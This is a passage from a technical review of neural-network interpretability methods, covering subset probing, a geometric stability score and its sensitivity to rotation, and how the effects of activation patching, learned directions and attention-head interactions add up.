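where δ lists the difference between the class averages for each neuron, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the neurons vary together within a class. Because of Σ⁻¹, each neuron's weight depends on the others, so a neuron with δᵢ = 0 can still get a large weight if it shares noise with an informative one.

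Differences in scale also distort the ranking of coordinates. A coordinate that varies 100 times as much as another needs only a hundredth of the weight to make the same contribution. Ranking by weight therefore moves large outlier coordinates down, while ranking by the difference in averages moves them up. Standardising the coordinates first fixes this, but it doesn't show which neurons are only cancelling noise.

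### Errors from probing a subset

The simplest error is a false negative, where a random subset misses the few neurons that carry a property. Careful selection can also miss a property if it considers only single neurons. Such a search would find no reliable detector for "social security" in ordinary text, although three neurons together detect it reliably.

The opposite error is to locate a property in the selected neurons when the remaining neurons would have predicted it just as well. Blicharz and Grunwald tested for this by replacing the selected neurons with their averages in a probe trained on all 9,216 neurons. Accuracy fell by only 0.03–0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators, and by 1.06 for the sixth, Cohere. With the selected neurons held constant, the probe could use only the others, and it still reached accuracies of about 89–99%. Blicharz and Grunwald rightly conclude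 that the information is redundant and that their selected set is one of several that would work. This is much like the diffused redundancy in image classifiers.

They also copied the selected neurons' values from AI-written texts into human-written ones. This changed the probe's prediction on 1.1–8.2% of the human texts, about ten to sixteen times as often as copying the values of equally many random neurons. They describe the selected neurons as sufficient to drive the probe's predictions, but over 90% of them did not change. BERT did no further computation on the patched values, so the experiment shows which neurons the probe relies on, not which ones BERT uses.

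When many neurons carry the same information, equally good probes can also produce different lists of neurons. Suppose 20 neurons are interchangeable and any five are enough. Two probes that each use five at random will share 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 neurons on average. Small differences in the training data could determine which five each probe uses, and a researcher who saw only one list might treat those neurons as special.

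The lists in the BERT study were much more stable, with two runs for the same generator typically differing in only 13–20% of the selected neurons. But any two runs shared at least about three quarters of their training texts, and the researchers had chosen the strength of the penalty and the number of texts partly to make the lists stable. A stable list can also leave out good alternatives, because a penalty that favours few neurons may consistently pick the slightly better of two near-copies. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeatedly removing the selected neurons and rerunning the search to find the redundant neurons that a single search misses.

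## Measuring whether two halves of a layer have the same geometry

Raju's *Geometric Stability* proposes a score, called Shesha, for how similarly two halves of a layer arrange the same inputs. It requires only the activations, not labels or a second network. A single large coordinate can make the two halves arrange the inputs quite differently.

### Computing the score

The calculation has five steps:

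1. Record the network's states for a set of inputs in a table X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate.
2. Divide the coordinates at random into two equal halves, A and B.
3. In each half, compute the cosine distance between every pair of inputs. This is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. The result is one RDM per half.
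4. Rank the pairs from closest to farthest in each RDM, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's correlation, ρₛ).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30 random divisions and take the average.

As a formula,

S(X) = (1/30) Σₖ ρₛ(D(X_Aₖ), D(X_Bₖ))

where D is the list of distances and k counts the divisions. The score is 1 if every division puts the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Thirty divisions seem to be enough. When Raju repeated the calculation with other random divisions for 15 vision models, the score changed by 0.005 on average.

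Raju's smallest example has four inputs and four coordinates:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The state holds two yes-or-no properties, each stored twice. The first is in h₁ and h₃, and the second is in h₂ and h₄. There are only three ways to divide four coordinates into two pairs, so one can average over all of them. These are the cosine distances for two of the divisions:

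| Inputs | h₁ and h₂ | h₃ and h₄ | h₁ and h₃ | h₂ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

Putting h₁ and h₂ in one half and h₃ and h₄ in the other gives each half a copy of both properties, so the distances match and the correlation is 1. The correlation is also 1 when h₁ and h₄ are in one half and h₂ and h₃ are in the other. But if h₁ and h₃ are in one half and h₂ and h₄ are in the other, one half has only the first property and the other has only the second, so the correlation is −0.5. The score is the average over the three splits, (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

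### Rotating the state changes the score

Rotating this state onto its principal axes puts each property in its own coordinate, and the other two coordinates are always 0. After dropping those two, the only possible division separates the two properties, so the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The rotation preserves the state's information and the distances between whole states, and the CKA between the two versions is exactly 1.

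Raju shows the same effect in a larger simulation. Five hidden variables, mixed at random across 64 coordinates with a little noise, produced a score of 0.903 over 200 inputs. Rotating the states onto their principal axes lowered the score to −0.008, while CKA stayed at 1.000. Every coordinate had depended on all five variables before the rotation, but afterwards five coordinates held almost all the variation, and the two halves never shared any of those five.

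Rotating the state doesn't change a full-state linear probe's predictions if one rotates the probe's weights too, so the states that scored 0.903 and −0.008 have equally good full-state probes. One therefore can't conclude from a low score that a full-state probe will fail or that a concept lacks a linear direction. In the revised version, Raju warns against treating the score as a property of the content alone when comparing models, because the same content can have different scores along different axes.

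### What a low score can mean

In Raju's four-coordinate example, a division scores badly when each half holds a different property. But halves can also disagree when both contain a fair sample of everything. Suppose a layer has d coordinates and its main directions of variation have random orientations. If the states are roughly normally distributed, the correlation between the halves' distances is about

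(d − D)/(d + D)

where D is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which the states vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². In one of Raju's simulations, with 512 coordinates and a D of about 5, the formula predicts 0.98 and the measured score was 0.97. For a layer of 1,000 coordinates, it gives 0.98 if D is 10, 0.82 if D is 100, and 0.43 if D is 400. If every coordinate varies independently and equally, D equals d and the score is 0. So a low score can simply mean that the layer represents many different things, with little repetition.

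A few very large coordinates can also lower the score. Standardising all the coordinates first would show how much of the disagreement comes from those few.

The score also understates how well a half represents the whole layer. For distances that add up across coordinates, such as squared Euclidean distances, if the two halves' distances have equal variance and correlate at r, each half's distances correlate at √((1 + r)/2) with the whole layer's. In the two-circle network, the groups correlate at −0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.5 with the full state, which matches the formula. Even if the halves were uncorrelated, each would correlate at 0.71 with the whole, because each contributes half of the total distance.

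### Comparing the score with CKA

The headline result of *Geometric Stability* comes from 2,463 sets of activations or other measurements. Raju took representations of text, images, audio, video, protein sequences, gene activity in single cells, and recordings from mouse brains, and altered them in various ways. Raju then computed the stability score of each version and its average CKA with three references, including the original. Over all 2,463, the correlation between the two measures was −0.01. By type of alteration, it was anything but zero:

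| Version | Number | Correlation between stability and CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of the coordinates | 201 | +0.92 |
| Random projection | 395 | +0.89 |
| Coordinates with the most variance | 287 | +0.62 |
| Added noise | 395 | +0.58 |
| Normalised | 158 | +0.34 |
| Unaltered | 79 | +0.31 |
| Principal components | 948 | −0.47 |

The overall correlation averages strong associations in opposite directions, so it depends on how many altered versions of each kind were included. If principal components had made up less than 38% of the total, it would probably have been positive. The paper's January version used the overall correlation to argue that stability and similarity are empirically uncorrelated, but the revision attributes it to the mix of alterations.

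The January version also interpreted the low scores after PCA as compression damage that CKA doesn't detect. But the scores can fall without such damage, because PCA changes the axes as well as discarding components. In the revision's four-coordinate example, the score falls by a full point with no loss of information.

The revision narrows a third claim from January, that the stability score detects fine structure that similarity measures ignore. The January version based this on a simulation in which deleting the largest principal component reduced the CKA with the original from 1 to 0.27, but the stability score only from 0.98 to 0.96. The stability score barely fell because it compares two halves of the altered state with each other, and both have lost the same component, whereas CKA compares the altered state with the original, which still has it. In a further simulation, Raju added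 noise only to the minor components, which together held 10% of the variance. The score didn't respond to small amounts of noise any sooner than CKA did.

### Stability in 170 vision models

To compare trained networks, Raju computed the score for the penultimate layers of 170 vision models on six image collections. These were the four that Vedant Nanda and colleagues used in their work on diffused redundancy, plus DTD (textures) and EuroSAT (satellite images). Raju also computed LogME, which uses a model's features and a collection's labels to estimate how well the features will support classifying the images. A higher score means a better fit.

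DINOv2, a family of image models that learn without labels, combined high LogME with low stability. The table gives the results for its largest member, DINOv2-giant, with rank 1 as the highest of the 170 models:

| Collection | LogME rank | Stability score | Stability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.41 | 160 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 0.32 | 158 |
| Flowers | 3 | 0.15 | 168 |
| DTD | 30 | 0.50 | 129 |
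| EuroSAT | 16 | 0.99 | 4 |
| Oxford Pets | 30 | 0.57 | 141 |

The same network with the same axes scored 0.15 on flowers and 0.99 on satellite images, so any report of a model's stability needs to name the inputs. Most models scored well on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. This may be because the states vary in fewer independent directions on satellite images than on photographs of flowers, but Raju's results don't establish the reason.

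DINOv2 also had the highest participation ratio in the benchmark, so Raju concludes that its low stability can't be due to having too few dimensions. By the formula above, variation in many directions would lower the score, so it may be part of the explanation. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a score of 0.41 would require a D of about 41% of the number of coordinates, which seems too high for photographs of ten kinds of object. Large values in a few coordinates could account for some of the rest.

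In January, with 93 or 94 models, Raju found a correlation of −0.44 between LogME and stability on Oxford Pets and inferred that training for transfer reduces stability, an effect Raju called a "geometric tax". In the revision, Raju finds no general trade-off. The correlation across the 36 families is +0.21, not statistically significant, and models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, often do well on both measures. Raju now uses "geometric tax" only for individual cases such as DINOv2. The January version also reported that networks that process images at several scales were more stable on five of the six collections, but with the revision's larger sample this advantage is significant only on Flowers.

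DINOv3 has much higher stability than its predecessor, DINOv2, and still transfers well. Its training includes a new step called Gram anchoring, which might be responsible. But the two models differ in several other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Raju says that isolating it would take an experiment that changes one part of the training while keeping the architecture fixed.

In one experiment in the revision, Raju changed only one part of the training by using sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights that still work well after small changes. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from 15 random seeds, the best setting raised stability from 0.81 with ordinary training to 0.87. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 94.9% to about 95.5%. On CIFAR-100, stability rose only from 0.81 to 0.82. Training can therefore affect the score, but the size of the effect depends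 on the task.

### Do unstable layers give unreliable probes?

If two halves of a layer arrange inputs differently, one might expect probes on different halves to vary in accuracy. Raju tested this with all 170 models and six collections. For each model and collection, Raju drew 100 random halves of the coordinates, standardised them, trained a linear probe on each half, and measured its accuracy on test images. The training and test images stayed the same, so only the choice of coordinates differed. The standard deviation of the 100 accuracies measures how much that choice affects accuracy.

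LogME was a much better guide to this variability than stability was, so Raju also computed partial correlations, which remove the part of an association that a third variable explains. Write S for stability, V for the variability of the probes and L for LogME. The partial correlation of S and V is

(r_SV − r_SL·r_VL)/√((1 − r_SL²)(1 − r_VL²))

where each r is an ordinary rank correlation. A negative value means that, among models with similar LogME, those with higher stability had steadier probes.

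| Collection | Stability and variability | The same, controlling for LogME | LogME and variability, controlling for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.86 |
| DTD | −0.41 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| EuroSAT | −0.69 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| Flowers | +0.38 | +0.09 | −0.83 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.71 |

The raw correlations range from −0.69 to +0.38, and the one for Oxford Pets is not significant. On Flowers, models with higher stability had less steady probes. LogME explains most of this reversal. On Flowers, the families with higher LogME tended to have lower stability, and models with higher LogME had steadier probes. After controlling for LogME, the association is significantly negative on the other five collections and indistinguishable from zero on Flowers.

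The remaining effect of stability is modest. Based on squared partial correlations, stability accounts for about 10% of the remaining variation in rank on CIFAR-10 and 26% on CIFAR-100, while LogME accounts for 88% and 74%. One reason for caution is that a probe that is right on nearly every image has little room to vary. When Raju controlled for average probe accuracy instead of LogME, the correlations were between −0.46 and −0.57 on four collections, but close to zero and not significant on Flowers and Oxford Pets.

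DINOv2 shows most clearly that a model can have low stability and still give reliable probes. Its probes on CIFAR-10 were among the steadiest despite its low stability there. On CIFAR-100 and Flowers, it had low stability but very high LogME, which went with steady probes in both collections. Fitting a probe's weights can compensate for differences in geometry. Standardising may also matter, because it stops large coordinates from dominating a probe, while the stability score uses the coordinates at their original scale.

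Training probes on several random subsets is therefore a better test of whether a probe depends on the choice of neurons than computing the stability score. The score is more useful when there are no labels to train a probe with, or when the researcher wants to study the distances themselves. The results for halves also don't show what happens with fifty neurons out of several thousand, since smaller random subsets vary more.

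### Stability and steering

The steering experiments described earlier appear in both the January version of *Geometric Stability* and *The Geometric Canary*, from April 2026. Agreement between halves of a sentence embedding predicted steerability only on synthetic sentences, whereas a label-aware measure also predicted it on real data. Raju calls this measure "supervised stability", but it doesn't divide the coordinates at all. Its formula is

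ρₛ(D(X), D_y)

where D(X) contains the distances between whole embeddings, and D_y is 0 for two inputs with the same label and a positive constant for two with different labels. The measure is high when inputs with the same label lie close together. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change it, and its success is no evidence that steering needs neuron subsets to agree.

Other measures of the whole embedding did about as well. The Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score both assess how clearly the classes separate. Procrustes alignment assesses how well two sets of vectors match after the best rotation. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability:

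| Measure | Synthetic sentences | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-aware measure | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Silhouette score | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Agreement between halves | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The text of both papers gives a correlation of 0.35, not 0.22, for agreement between halves on the inference task, and calls it not significant. But *The Geometric Canary* reports that a correlation of 0.34 for another measure on the same 35 models is significant (p = 0.044), so 0.22 is more consistent with a non-significant result. The association is weak with either figure, and after controlling for the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score, it was 0.10 or less on all three datasets, including the synthetic one. The label-aware measure kept partial correlations of 0.62 to 0.76, which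 Raju takes as evidence that it captures more than class separation.

Raju measured steerability as the largest drop in a probe's accuracy after shifts of up to 2 units, which may explain why so many measures predicted it. If a shift is large enough to put every input on the same side of a yes-or-no probe's threshold, and the classes are equally common, accuracy falls to 50%. A probe that began at 95% then loses 45 points, while one that began at 70% loses 20. In that case, the most "steerable" models are those whose probes were most accurate before the shift, and any measure of class separation should predict steerability. On the inference task, moving along the probe's direction reduced accuracy only 1.3 times as much as moving in random directions, so much of that drop wasn't specific to the concept.

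*The Geometric Canary* also reports that Shesha measures about twice as much change as CKA when a base language model is trained to follow instructions. The paper defines this version of Shesha as 1 minus the rank correlation between the RDMs of whole embeddings before and after that training. Rotation leaves these RDMs unchanged, so the difference can't come from sensitivity to rotation, which is Raju's explanation. It must have another source, such as the use of ranks, and it gives no information about halves of a layer.

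### Replication

Raju is the sole author of both papers. The code and a Python package that computes the score are public, but there is no known independent replication. The only other known published use of the score is also Raju's. *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (Raju, 2026) applies it to recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in spatial memory. Chickadees, which store food in thousands of places and later retrieve it, had an average score of 0.245, compared with 0.166 for zebra finches, which don't store food.

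These recordings contain very few neurons. To make the species comparable, Raju reduced the chickadee recordings to six neurons each, leaving three in each half. Only 30 of the 39 chickadee sessions had enough neurons for this comparison, and there were only eight finch sessions. The difference between species remained (p = 0.025). On a simpler measure, which compares the average firing rates of different subsets of neurons at each location, the finches scored slightly higher than the chickadees (0.167 against 0.058), but the difference was not significant.

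## How the effects of patched parts add up

Raju's stability score compares how two halves of a layer arrange inputs, but it doesn't measure the effect of patching either half. If a patch changes the layer's state only slightly, the effect of patching one part plus the effect of patching the rest approximately equals the effect of patching the whole layer.

### The additive rule

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let z measure the output, for instance as a logit difference, and let w be its gradient, so that wᵢ is the rate at which z rises as coordinate i increases. If the state changes so little that these rates stay constant, copying the coordinates in subset A changes the output by

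e(A) ≈ Σ wᵢΔᵢ, summed over the coordinates in A

Copying the complement of A changes the output by the sum of wᵢΔᵢ over the coordinates outside A. Adding this to the effect of copying A gives w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. So the effect of copying A is greater than the effect of copying the whole state exactly when copying the complement alone lowers the output.

In the earlier network, which outputs h₁ − h₂, the products wᵢΔᵢ are 2 and −2, so patching both coordinates leaves the output unchanged. Adding the products gives the exact effect here because the output is a weighted sum. In other networks, researchers use this method as a fast approximation of patching, called attribution patching, because one gradient calculation gives wᵢΔᵢ for every coordinate.

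When the rule holds, two complementary halves with equal effects each have half the effect of the whole, and one half can match the whole only if the other has no effect. So a researcher who expects patching the whole state to have the same effect as patching subset A is assuming that the remaining coordinates have no effect, which is the opposite of assuming that the subsets agree.

### How a direction can exceed the whole state

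*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the rule for any division of a state into perpendicular parts, including directions that mix coordinates. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by about (w·d)(d·Δ). Summing these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions again gives w·Δ.

Their smallest example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The two inputs differ only in the first neuron, but the output responds equally to a change in either neuron. Patching along a direction at angle φ from Δ has an effect of cos φ (cos φ + sin φ). This is largest at 22.5°, halfway between Δ and w, where it equals (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207.

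| Patch | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First neuron | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction at 22.5° | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The variable that distinguishes the inputs is entirely in the first neuron, and patching that neuron has an effect of exactly 1. Patching along the direction at 22.5° has a larger effect because it also raises the second neuron by 0.354, although that neuron has the same value on both inputs. Patching along the perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it lowers the second neuron by the same amount.

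For any pair of inputs, the largest effect from patching one direction is (w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)/2. When the angle θ between w and Δ is less than 90°, this is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state. The ratio is 1.5 at 60°, 3.4 at 80° and 6.2 at 85°. Large ratios should be common, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. At 90°, patching the whole state has no effect but patching the best direction still does, which is the geometry behind the dormant-pathway illusion.

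Sometimes one part of the network offsets another's effect. With Δ = (2, −1) and the same gradient, patching the first neuron adds 2 to the output, patching the second subtracts 1, and patching the whole state adds 1. The second neuron's activation does differ between the inputs, and that difference lowers the output. An effect larger than the whole state's can therefore come either from a part whose effect the rest of the network offsets or from a direction that moves the state in a way the inputs never do, and the size of the effect doesn't show which.

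### Distributed alignment search and its objectives

DAS searches for a direction, or a subspace of several directions. It starts from a random direction, patches base runs along it with values from source runs, and scores the patched outputs with a loss. It then adjusts the direction to lower the loss and repeats, without changing the network's weights.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the patched network gives to the source input's answer. This loss keeps falling as p rises towards 1. If copying the whole state would give p = 0.7, patching a direction that gives p = 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.36 to 0.11. Training therefore favours directions that give a higher p than copying the whole state would.

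Other losses, such as a squared error, can penalise any difference between the patch's effect and a target value. CDAS, a recent variant, compares the patched network's whole prediction for the next token with its prediction on the source input. Some methods don't run the patch during training at all. A linear probe learns from the states and their labels, and the difference of means subtracts the average state of one class from that of another.

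Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks include subject–verb agreement, facts about cities and the sentiment of film reviews. In each task, the base and source inputs have different correct next words, and z is the log odds of the source's word over the base's. The total effect T is the change in z from replacing the whole input.

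They used whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training. They began at the readout, the last layer's output at the final token. Only a rescaling step and the conversion to logits come after it, so copying the whole state there always has an effect of exactly T.

At the readout, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a direction with an effect reliably above T in 1,124 combinations of task and model. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of them, and its median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. Changing only the loss, while starting from the same random directions, removed most of the excess. DAS with a squared error aimed at T ended a median of 3.0% from T, and the CDAS loss gave medians of 0.91T to 1.06T.

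The angle between the gradient and the average change in the state predicted the largest possible effect before any training. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a predicted maximum of 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole state. The predictions were typically within 2–6% of the largest effect found by search.

Nearly all the failures to exceed T came from sentences in which the base input's word was "ever". The models already gave this word a probability of less than 1%, so lowering that probability further barely reduced the cross-entropy loss, although it would have raised the log odds considerably.

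DAS doesn't seem to have reached effects above T by leaving out an opposing effect of the change in noun. The agreement tasks in CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues (2024), change the noun as well as its number, as from "senators" to "minister". When Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that differed only in number, DAS still had median effects of 1.20T to 2.14T, almost the same as before. Changing only the noun had no average effect on the output.

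### Learned effects inside the network

In earlier layers, copying the state at one position usually has an effect smaller than T, because other positions still carry the base input's information. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of whole-state patching at each of 18,221 places in six small models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these places, typically by 0.14T.

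At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output significantly, but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04T and nine in ten below 0.43T.

Much of the excess depended on attention. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz froze these weights at their values in the base run, which removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

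Attention weights respond very unevenly to changes in the scores from which the network computes them. A position with a weight of 1% hardly gains influence until its score has risen by about log(100) ≈ 4.6, which brings its weight to about one half. A learned direction may raise the score that far even when the actual difference between the two inputs doesn't.

In earlier layers, too, the effect depended on the training target. With a squared-error loss targeting T, DAS again had a larger effect than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.09T. When the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, DAS ended close to it, as expected. The same place can therefore contain directions with very different effects, and the size of a learned effect partly reflects what the researcher trained for.

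Patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, even if the direction wasn't trained on that effect. Summed over all places and all but one group of tasks, the effect of patching along the difference of means was 0.88 times that of whole-state patching. It was 0.93 times for the average gradient and 2.11 times for the direction halfway between the two.

### Rescoring a benchmark

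CausalGym ranks seven methods for finding a direction by how much their patches change the log odds on 29 tasks. In its published results, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS consistently finds the features with the largest causal effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they fixed this, probes and the difference of means rose to nearly the level of whole-state patching on those tasks, and DAS stayed above it in all five model sizes they re-ran. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

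A better choice of places to patch doesn't explain why DAS scored higher than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole state at the places where DAS had done best, and DAS still outscored it there by 1.02–1.08 times the gap between the two methods' overall scores.

CausalGym also reports selectivity, a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. DAS had higher selectivity than whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine model sizes. DAS may be useful for finding a small part of the state that can change the output, but its high score isn't evidence that this part represents the concept better than the other methods' directions do.

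### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Try it both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
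3. If the learned effect is above zero but the reference is not, do not conclude that the network uses this place.

In each case, they also repeated the learned patch with frozen attention. They applied the check to Qwen2.5-0.5B reading two versions of a short film review. One version calls the film sweet and says the writer cherished it, and the other uses "vile" and "hated". The table gives all effects as multiples of T.

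| Place | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Without the reference, "cherished" at layer 10 would look more important than "sweet" at layer 2, but whole-state patching reverses that order. Freezing attention removes almost all of the learned effect at "cherished" but none of it at the readout, where no attention follows.

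A learned direction may carry only part of what the network uses, so a ratio below 1 doesn't count against it. A direction can also have a ratio of 1 without being the right one. For example, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching along w has the same effect as patching the whole state, although w isn't the direction in which the inputs differ.

### Where the first-order rule fails

The additive rule assumes that the gradient stays constant throughout the patch. This is nearly true at the readout. In a typical task, the rule's estimate for the whole state was within 0.05–3.8% of T, depending on the model. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits. In that model, the best direction exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit.

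Inside the network the rule is much less accurate. At 4,894 of the 18,221 places, at least one DAS direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The predicted excess ranked the places only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The three-step check doesn't depend on these predictions, because it compares two measured effects.

A single direction also has to work for many pairs of inputs. Suppose one pair changes only the first neuron, another changes only the second, and each neuron alone determines the output for its pair. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1 on both pairs, but copying along any single direction has an average effect of at most ½. The same problem arose in a task with twenty names, where even the best direction stayed below T in every model. DAS exceeded T on that task only with a subspace of 16 or more dimensions.

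The tests cover models without instruction tuning, and only six models with fewer than about a billion parameters have full maps of the earlier layers. A computer proof checker verified the mathematics but not the experiments.

### AND and OR

Even when a patch uses actual neurons rather than a learned direction, its effect can depend on the values of the other neurons. The additive rule leaves out this interaction.

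Suppose that two neurons are both 1 on a clean input and both 0 on a corrupted one. In an AND network, the output is h₁h₂, which is 1 only if both neurons are 1. In an OR network, the output is h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂, which is 1 if at least one of them is. The table shows how much denoising restores and how much noising removes:

| Experiment | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise either neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise both | 1 | 1 |
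| Noise either neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Noise both | 1 | 1 |

In the OR network, the separate denoising effects add up to 2, twice the true total, while the noising effects add up to 0. In the AND network, the denoising effects add up to 0 and the noising effects add up to 2.

The gradient halfway between the two inputs is (½, ½) in both the AND and OR networks, so the additive rule predicts an effect of ½ for each neuron and 1 for the pair. The prediction is correct for the pair. For a single neuron, it equals the average of the noising and denoising effects but matches neither.

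Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary AND circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines it with "Peace" to produce the answer. Noising shows that the two word embeddings, the copying component and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

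OR circuits occur when a model has backup components that take over if another component fails. The backups usually replace only part of the lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70% of it. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 10 to a logit would lower the logit by only 3.

### Interactions between attention heads

Attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. Later layers receive the sum of one head's output and everything else in the stream, so one can treat these as two parts of the state. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use this division to separate a head's effect from its interaction with the rest. Writing Y for the output:

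Denoising effect = Y(head clean, rest corrupted) − Y(both corrupted)

Noising effect = Y(both clean) − Y(head corrupted, rest clean)

Interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction is +1 for either neuron in the AND network and −1 in the OR network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show that it equals

δ_headᵀ H δ_rest

where the two δs are the changes in the head's output and in the rest between the clean and corrupted inputs, and H is the average curvature of the output over the states between them. The interaction is therefore zero if either part stays the same or if later layers simply add their effects. It tends to be small when the two inputs are nearly alike.

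This explains why noising and denoising agree in some studies and not in others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each effect and compared the two rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, the correlation was 0.919. When they used three new names, so that no name occurred twice, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

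The table gives the average effects of some of the heads over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts with new names. The output measure is the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name. L9H9 stands for head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
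| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L10H7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising but only twelfth by noising. L9H6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, where corrupting it improves the model's answer. L5H5 ranks second by noising but has almost no effect when denoised, because the corrupted prompt lacks the repeated name that the other heads depend on. Selecting heads by only one ranking would leave out a whole group of heads that the circuit uses.

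Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe denoising as the pure effect of a head and noising as that effect plus an interaction. One could equally call noising the pure effect and denoising that effect minus the interaction, because swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" exchanges their roles, up to sign. Each experiment correctly measures the head's effect in one context, and the interaction is how much that effect differs between the two contexts.

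The interaction also doesn't show which other component is responsible. L9H9's large negative value suggests that backup heads replace it, but three of the four backup heads that behave most like it had almost the same effect whether or not the researchers ablated the heads that copy the right name. The effect of another backup head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L10H7's noising effect changed much more, from −1.25 to +0.27, so this head, which normally hurts the answer, began to help.

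The averages also don't show how much the effects varied between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit, the denoising effect varied by more than its average size.

### Patching several heads at once

When researchers patch a group of heads, the total effect includes an interaction term for every pair, every set of three, and so on. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit have about 67 million such terms. The effects of the individual heads therefore don't determine the effect of the group.

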